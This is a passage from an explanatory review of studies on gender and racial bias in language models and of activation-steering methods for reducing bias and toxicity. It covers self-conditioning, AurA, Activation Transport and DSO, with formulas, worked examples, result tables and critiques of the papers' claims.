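Confidence also fell when the team added "White" or "cisgender", which people usually leave unsaid. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that the models rely more on memorised text than on reasoning. Part of the fall may have a simpler explanation. The test measures the probability that the occupation is the next word after "refers to the". A model about to answer "the rich mechanic" would put much of its probability on "rich", and would look unsure even though it had identified the right person. This could also explain why describing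 the other person made little difference in the clear sentences. It explains the mechanic results less well, because there the model moved further towards the wrong person.

### Bias during training

In *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025), Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues tracked bias during the training of Pythia-6.9b, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters. They gave the model WinoBias sentences and asked for the gender of one of the two people, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as the options. They measured the rank of the correct word among all the words the model could have produced, and how far the probability of each option was from the ideal, in which the correct one gets 100%. They defined unfairness as the gap in these measures between cases where "male" was correct and cases where "female" was.

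After about 80,000 training steps, the model kept improving at answering "male", and the gap between its performance on "male" and "female" widened. Stopping training there would have cut the gap from 0.73 to 0.05, which the team calls a 92.5% gain in fairness, but lowered accuracy by 1.7% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. An ordinary score for stereotyped answers barely changed at that point.

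Stopping a commercial model's training early on this evidence would be rash. The team chose the stopping point using one dataset and one kind of bias, and warned that stopping early could have unintended effects on others. They also said that it works around the bias without removing it. Their finding that larger models can be more biased comes from comparing Pythia-6.9b with a version about a fortieth of its size, which made fewer assumptions when a person's gender was unstated. In the prompting studies, the larger Llama 3 model was less biased.

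### From pronoun tests to decisions about people

Pronoun tests are good at isolating a cause, because if only the pronoun changes and the answer changes with it, the pronoun is responsible. This makes them useful for comparing models, prompts or stages of training. However, they cover only two genders, English sentences and American occupations, and the main experiments in these five papers used open models that other organisations had released by 2024.

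None of the papers tests a real decision. Khan and colleagues suggest that the errors they found could lead a hiring system to mark down a CV that mentions a society for Hispanic scientists, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to convert a mathematical gap into an amount of social harm, and that machine learning researchers should not decide alone how much disparity is acceptable.

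Tests of a model's decisions can also miss differences inside the model. In a draft paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. Their main model, Gemma-3-12B, treated the two groups alike in both its approvals and its confidence. Inside the network, however, the difference between the groups grew from layer to layer. Adding that difference back into the middle layers reversed nearly all of the decisions in some tests.

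They had multiplied the difference by a factor of between 5 and 40, so the experiment shows that the model holds information that can change its decisions, but not that the information does so in ordinary use. In a result closer to a practical risk, a second language model was used to reword the prompt and found versions that produced significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even though the prompts contained no open request for it.

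*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit published in February by the nonprofit AI Forensics, also tested Apple's on-device model with ambiguous pronouns. Across 70,000 scenarios, the model assigned the pronoun to a particular profession in 77% of summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. The scenarios were artificial, and AppleInsider considered the audit's main flaw to be that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider reported no reply from Apple. By June, Apple had announced a new generation of its models, according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). No known source connects Apostoloff with the audited model.

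## Experiments that steer models from the inside

Apostoloff has also co-written four papers on activation steering, all with Zappella. The papers differ mainly in how they choose which activations to change and by how much. Steering is appealing partly because prompts often fail to remove a model's bias, as the bias studies showed.

### Holding units at a concept's usual values

The 2020 preprint on expert units became a paper at the 2022 ICML conference, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, by Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022). Their stated aim was to learn how language models generate text, and correcting gender bias was an application. They began with a formula for text that contains a chosen concept:

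p(x | y = c) ∝ p(y = c | x) · p(x)

Here x is a sentence, and y = c means that concept c is present in it. p(x) is high for sentences that read like ordinary language, and p(y = c | x) is high for sentences that contain the concept. Earlier methods used a separate model or a list of words to supply p(y = c | x). Suau and his co-authors proposed that expert units already in the language model could supply it.

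To find the experts for a concept, they collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contain it and a second set of sentences that don't. They recorded each unit's highest activation in each sentence and measured how well the unit separated the two sets using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Suppose a unit's activations are 0.9 and 0.6 for two sentences about birds, and 0.7 and 0.1 for two others. The bird sentences rank first and third by activation. Counting from the top, one out of one sentence is about birds at the first rank, and two out of three are at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

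The program ranks all the units by this score and takes the top k. While the model writes, the program holds each of these units at its average value for sentences that contain the concept, regardless of the input. The model then behaves as if the concept were already in the text. Because examples define the concept, the method can separate two meanings of one word, such as "lead" the metal and "lead" in a race.

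If k is too large, the text stops making sense. Suau and his co-authors had the 2019 model GPT-2 Large continue "Once upon a time" while they raised k for the concept "bird". With k at 80, out of the 414,720 units they analysed, the model wrote about ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings". With k at 200, it mostly repeated the word "bird".

For the bias test, they gave the smaller GPT-2 Medium 1,037 openings about people in various occupations, such as "The nurse said that". They raised k, the number of units steered, until the model was as likely to continue with "he" or "his" as with "she" or "her". This took a median of about 15 units (0.0067% of those analysed) when they steered towards "woman" and about 4 when they steered towards "man". Strong stereotypes took more units. Of the 16 openings that needed over 20 units to reach parity when steered towards "man", 15 were about nurses.

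Suau and colleagues compared self-conditioning with FUDGE, which uses a second network to adjust the probabilities of the next word, and PPLM-BoW, which steers the model towards a list of words. They measured perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts the text; lower perplexity usually means more natural text. At parity, the median perplexity was 69.5 for "woman" and 64.6 for "man" with self-conditioning, 85.4 and 83.3 with FUDGE, and 288 and 262 with PPLM-BoW. FUDGE and PPLM-BoW worked from a single word, "woman" or "man", and the researchers expected that a longer list could improve both methods' results.

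The main practical difficulty is that each opening needed its own k. A value that balances the pronouns for a doctor may be too small for a warrior and too large for a teacher. The initial bias predicted the required k fairly well (the correlation was −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man"), but the team left automating the choice of k for future work. Balancing the pronouns also doesn't remove other stereotypes, as in one of the team's own examples of balanced output, "The warrior desired that she may be able to bear children".

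### Turning toxic units down

Self-conditioning could add a concept but not remove one, because setting the expert units to zero did not work well. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) tried to remove toxic language and found that zeroing a few units helped a little, while zeroing too many ruined the model. Their method, AurA, instead reduces each unit's output in proportion to how well the unit detects toxic text.

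It measures detection by the AUROC, the chance that a unit responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random harmless one. A unit that is no better than a coin toss scores 0.5. For every unit above that level, AurA multiplies the activation by

1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A unit with a score of 0.75 therefore keeps half its activation, and one with 0.95 keeps a tenth. No setting needs tuning. The team used 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments from Wikipedia to find the units, then tested several models on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The zeroing results in the table use the best number of units the team found for each model.

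| Model | Toxicity with zeroing | Change in perplexity | Toxicity with AurA | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1.1 times lower | −0.01 | 2.1 times lower | +0.52 |
| MPT-7B | 1.1 times lower | +0.06 | 1.8 times lower | +0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.9 times lower | +1.94 | 1.7 times lower | +1.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 times lower | +0.54 | 2.2 times lower | +0.72 |

AurA clearly did better than zeroing on Falcon and MPT. On Llama 2 and Mistral, which have a newer internal design, zeroing removed more of the toxicity with slightly lower perplexity. Zeroing lowered Llama 2's score on common-sense questions by about 4 points, but not Mistral's, while AurA hardly affected Llama 2's score. AurA's main advantage on the newer models is therefore that it needs no search for the right number of units.

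AurA worked well alongside prompts. Instructions to avoid toxic language made Falcon-7B-instruct 1.28 times less toxic on average, and adding AurA made it 2.35 times less toxic. When the instructions asked for toxic language instead, AurA still halved the toxicity on average. It failed against a few instructions that told the model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues suggested that the Wikipedia comments did not capture those ideas, and that AurA had therefore not found the units involved. Any method that learns a concept from examples has the same weakness.

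A developer can build AurA permanently into a model by rescaling some of its weights, which adds no computation when the model runs. But this requires access to the weights, and the other three methods also require it in some form. A company that rents a closed model over the internet can't use them unless the owner offers steering as a service. The team also warned that a method for suppressing any concept could be used for censorship.

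### Mapping one distribution onto another

Many steering methods add the same amount to an activation every time, which can push it to values that were rare in training and have unpredictable effects. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) proposed Activation Transport, which matches the whole distribution of values. It draws on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

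The practical version gives each activation a its own straight-line map, with a strength setting λ:

T(a) = ωa + β

new activation = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

Setting λ to 0 leaves the activations unchanged, while 1 applies the map in full. To find ω and β, the program sorts the activations from each of the two sets of sentences, pairs them by rank, and fits a line to the pairs.

Suppose one unit gives 6, 2 and 4 for three toxic sentences and 5, 7 and 6 for three harmless ones. Sorted, these are 2, 4, 6 and 5, 6, 7, with averages of 4 and 6. The distances from the averages are −2, 0, 2 and −1, 0, 1. The slope ω is the sum of the products of these distances divided by the sum of the squared toxic ones, or 4 / 8 = 0.5, and β is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. (The paper's formula divides by the squared distances of the target values. That would give a slope of 2 and miss the targets, so it is evidently a misprint.)

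| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Harmless sentences | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Toxic values after adding 2 to each | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Toxic values after the linear map, λ = 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Toxic values after the linear map, λ = 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

Adding 2 gives the right average but leaves the values too spread out. The linear map corrects both the average and the spread. When the aim is to remove a concept, the program leaves unchanged any activation outside the range found in the examples, here 2 to 6, because the examples give no evidence about where to move it. The program fits the maps one layer at a time because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

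At full strength, the linear map cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% in Llama 3 8B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. The linear map reduced toxicity by factors of 7.5 and 4.3, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for AurA in the same test. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the linear map raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 33.2%.

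The team also tested a simpler version that only shifts the average, and it performed almost as well. It reduced toxicity by factors of 7.7 and 4.2 and raised Llama's TruthfulQA score to 32.9%. Matching the spread of values evidently mattered little for these tasks, but it made more difference to the strength setting. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma write about chosen subjects, the linear map worked best at about λ = 1, as the theory predicts, while the simpler version needed about 2.5 and an older method called ITI needed about 5. A setting that means the same thing across tasks saves much trial and error.

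The same method worked on image generators. The team used it to give pictures styles such as watercolour or cyberpunk. In the generator SDXL, it raised the share of images that a classifier recognised as having the chosen style from about 12% to 95%. It also helped with requests to leave something out. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says there isn't one, and the elephant faded as the team increased λ.

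The method treats each activation as independent and assumes a linear function is good enough. Like AurA, it depends on how well its examples represent the concept.

### Training the steering itself to reduce bias

Less toxicity is better, but fairness between two groups requires a balance, because pushing a model away from one stereotype can easily create the opposite one. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) designed Direct Steering Optimization for this problem. They posted the paper, *DSO*, in December 2025 and presented it at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference.

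The main tests used vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The model saw a picture of a man and a picture of a woman with the same job, and had to answer a question such as "Who is the doctor?", as if for a user with impaired sight. A fair model should choose each of them half the time. For each occupation o, the stereotype gap is

Δ(o) = P(answer fits the stereotype) − P(answer goes against it)

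The overall bias is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign. Suppose a model picks the man as the doctor 80% of the time and the woman as the nurse 70% of the time. The gaps are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Their plain average is only 0.1 because they partly cancel out, but their average size is 0.5. Some older methods reduced the plain average while leaving the bias within each occupation as large as before, or larger.

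DSO changes an activation h to

h + λ(ah + b)

and uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to find a and b for each unit. An answer earns −1 if it goes the way the model currently leans for that occupation, and +1 if it goes the other way. For the doctor above, the average reward is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6, which is the size of the gap with a minus sign. Raising the reward therefore reduces the bias directly. A small penalty discourages changes to units that don't need them. Training used only 600 examples.

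The next table gives the results for five models with no steering, moderate steering and full-strength steering. "Clear cases" are pairs of people with different jobs, where there is a right answer. MMMU is a general test of answering questions about images.

| Model | Bias (%) | Accuracy on clear cases (%) | MMMU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.7 → 22.9 → 15.9 | 95.7 → 95.1 → 94.0 | 41.3 → 39.9 → 36.0 |
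| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.8 → 15.4 → 8.7 | 96.5 → 95.7 → 80.0 | 46.0 → 44.9 → 37.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.9 → 23.5 → 10.7 | 92.4 → 90.5 → 82.8 | 40.2 → 41.0 → 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.5 → 19.3 → 15.0 | 95.4 → 95.9 → 95.4 | 46.7 → 48.1 → 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2 → 24.6 → 23.4 | 94.8 → 94.2 → 88.0 | 37.0 → 40.0 → 36.6 |

Gemma 3 12B lost over 40% of its bias with no measurable loss in performance. Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost two-thirds of its bias, but at full steering strength it also got one in five clear cases wrong. The moderate setting appears to do little harm to performance partly because the team chose it for each model to keep the MMMU score close to the original.

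The older methods did worse overall. ITI reduced the smaller Qwen model's bias to 21.8%, about as low as moderate DSO did, but it also lowered the model's MMMU score to 30.5%. Prompting the models to be fair made little difference to four of them and raised Llama's bias from 30.2% to 39.2%.

DSO also worked on language models, using the SynthBias sentences from the study of confidence. The bias of Qwen2.5 3B fell from 60.4% to 5.9%, and its accuracy on clear sentences apparently rose from 88.5% to 99.7%. But the model answered "don't know" to 45.6% of the clear sentences, up from 13.6%. The accuracy figure evidently leaves those answers out, since accuracy and the "don't know" rate add up to more than 100%. When those answers are included, the share of clear sentences that the model resolved correctly fell from about 76% to 54%. The larger Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar improvement, but its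 share fell only from about 87% to 82%.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that steering can't harm a model's other abilities much if the model's answers stay statistically close to the original ones. Their method was supposed to limit this distance, but according to the supplement to *DSO*, they trained without a limit and relied on λ to control the harm afterwards. The supplement mentions distances as large as 64, where the formula allows accuracy to change by more than 100 percentage points. The formula guarantees nothing at that distance, so the only evidence that other abilities are preserved comes from the tests.

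The team treated gender as having two values and did not test race or age. The supplement extends the mathematics to any number of groups but doesn't test this extension experimentally. It does show that the steering still works when the question is reworded. The main comparisons leave out fine-tuning, Activation Transport and LinEAS (a later Apple steering method not among Apostoloff's listed papers). The test is also artificial. When both people are doctors, the most useful answer for someone who can't see them is "both", but the instructions required the model to pick one.

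### Side effects and newer methods

A small study by Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment*, gives examples of steering that goes too far. They steered GPT-2 XL with directions such as "equality" and "impartial". In a hiring story, the unsteered model chose a candidate for being Christian, while the steered model chose the other candidate on merit. In a court story about a man named Farooq Hassan, the unsteered model called the defendant a violent threat, but the steered one wrote that he was not a party to the case. In a third story, the steered model described a Black student named Kwame Matthews as the first Asian-American woman to be university president. Three outputs from a 2019 model are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show that steering towards fairness can change the facts of a story.

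*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence, from tests of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. The tests measured how well each method made the model express a chosen concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. No activation steering method made the model express the concepts better than a well-written prompt did without also doing more damage.

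Prompts did badly in the DSO results, but the task there was different. A prompt can easily make a model mention birds, but making it choose men and women equally often over hundreds of separate conversations is harder, because no single answer shows whether it has complied. Yang and colleagues tested a simple shift of the average but none of Apostoloff's four methods. Side effects in long conversations are less well studied. *SteeringSafety* (2025), another set of tests, covers five methods in English and generates only 64 tokens, or pieces of words, per answer.

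Newer work on bias has not settled how well DSO works. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared GGSS, their method for vision-language models, with ten others, but not with DSO, and no independent comparison is known. GGSS finds the directions in which activations change when only a person's apparent race or gender changes, then rotates the activations away from them. It acts most strongly on the parts of an image that carry the most information about the person. GGSS reduced average bias by 55% to 90% across four models and changed scores on a general test by at most 0.6 points. These figures can't be compared with DSO's because the models and bias tests were different.

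Researchers still choose the strength by trial and error. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that tries a range of values and measures bias and accuracy at each. Sun and colleagues found that the strength that minimised bias also made models much worse at reporting the attribute in question, which would be a problem for a user who asks for a description of someone. On Qwen3-VL, a weaker setting achieved 55% of the reduction on one test of racial bias and kept race recognition within 4 points of its original level.
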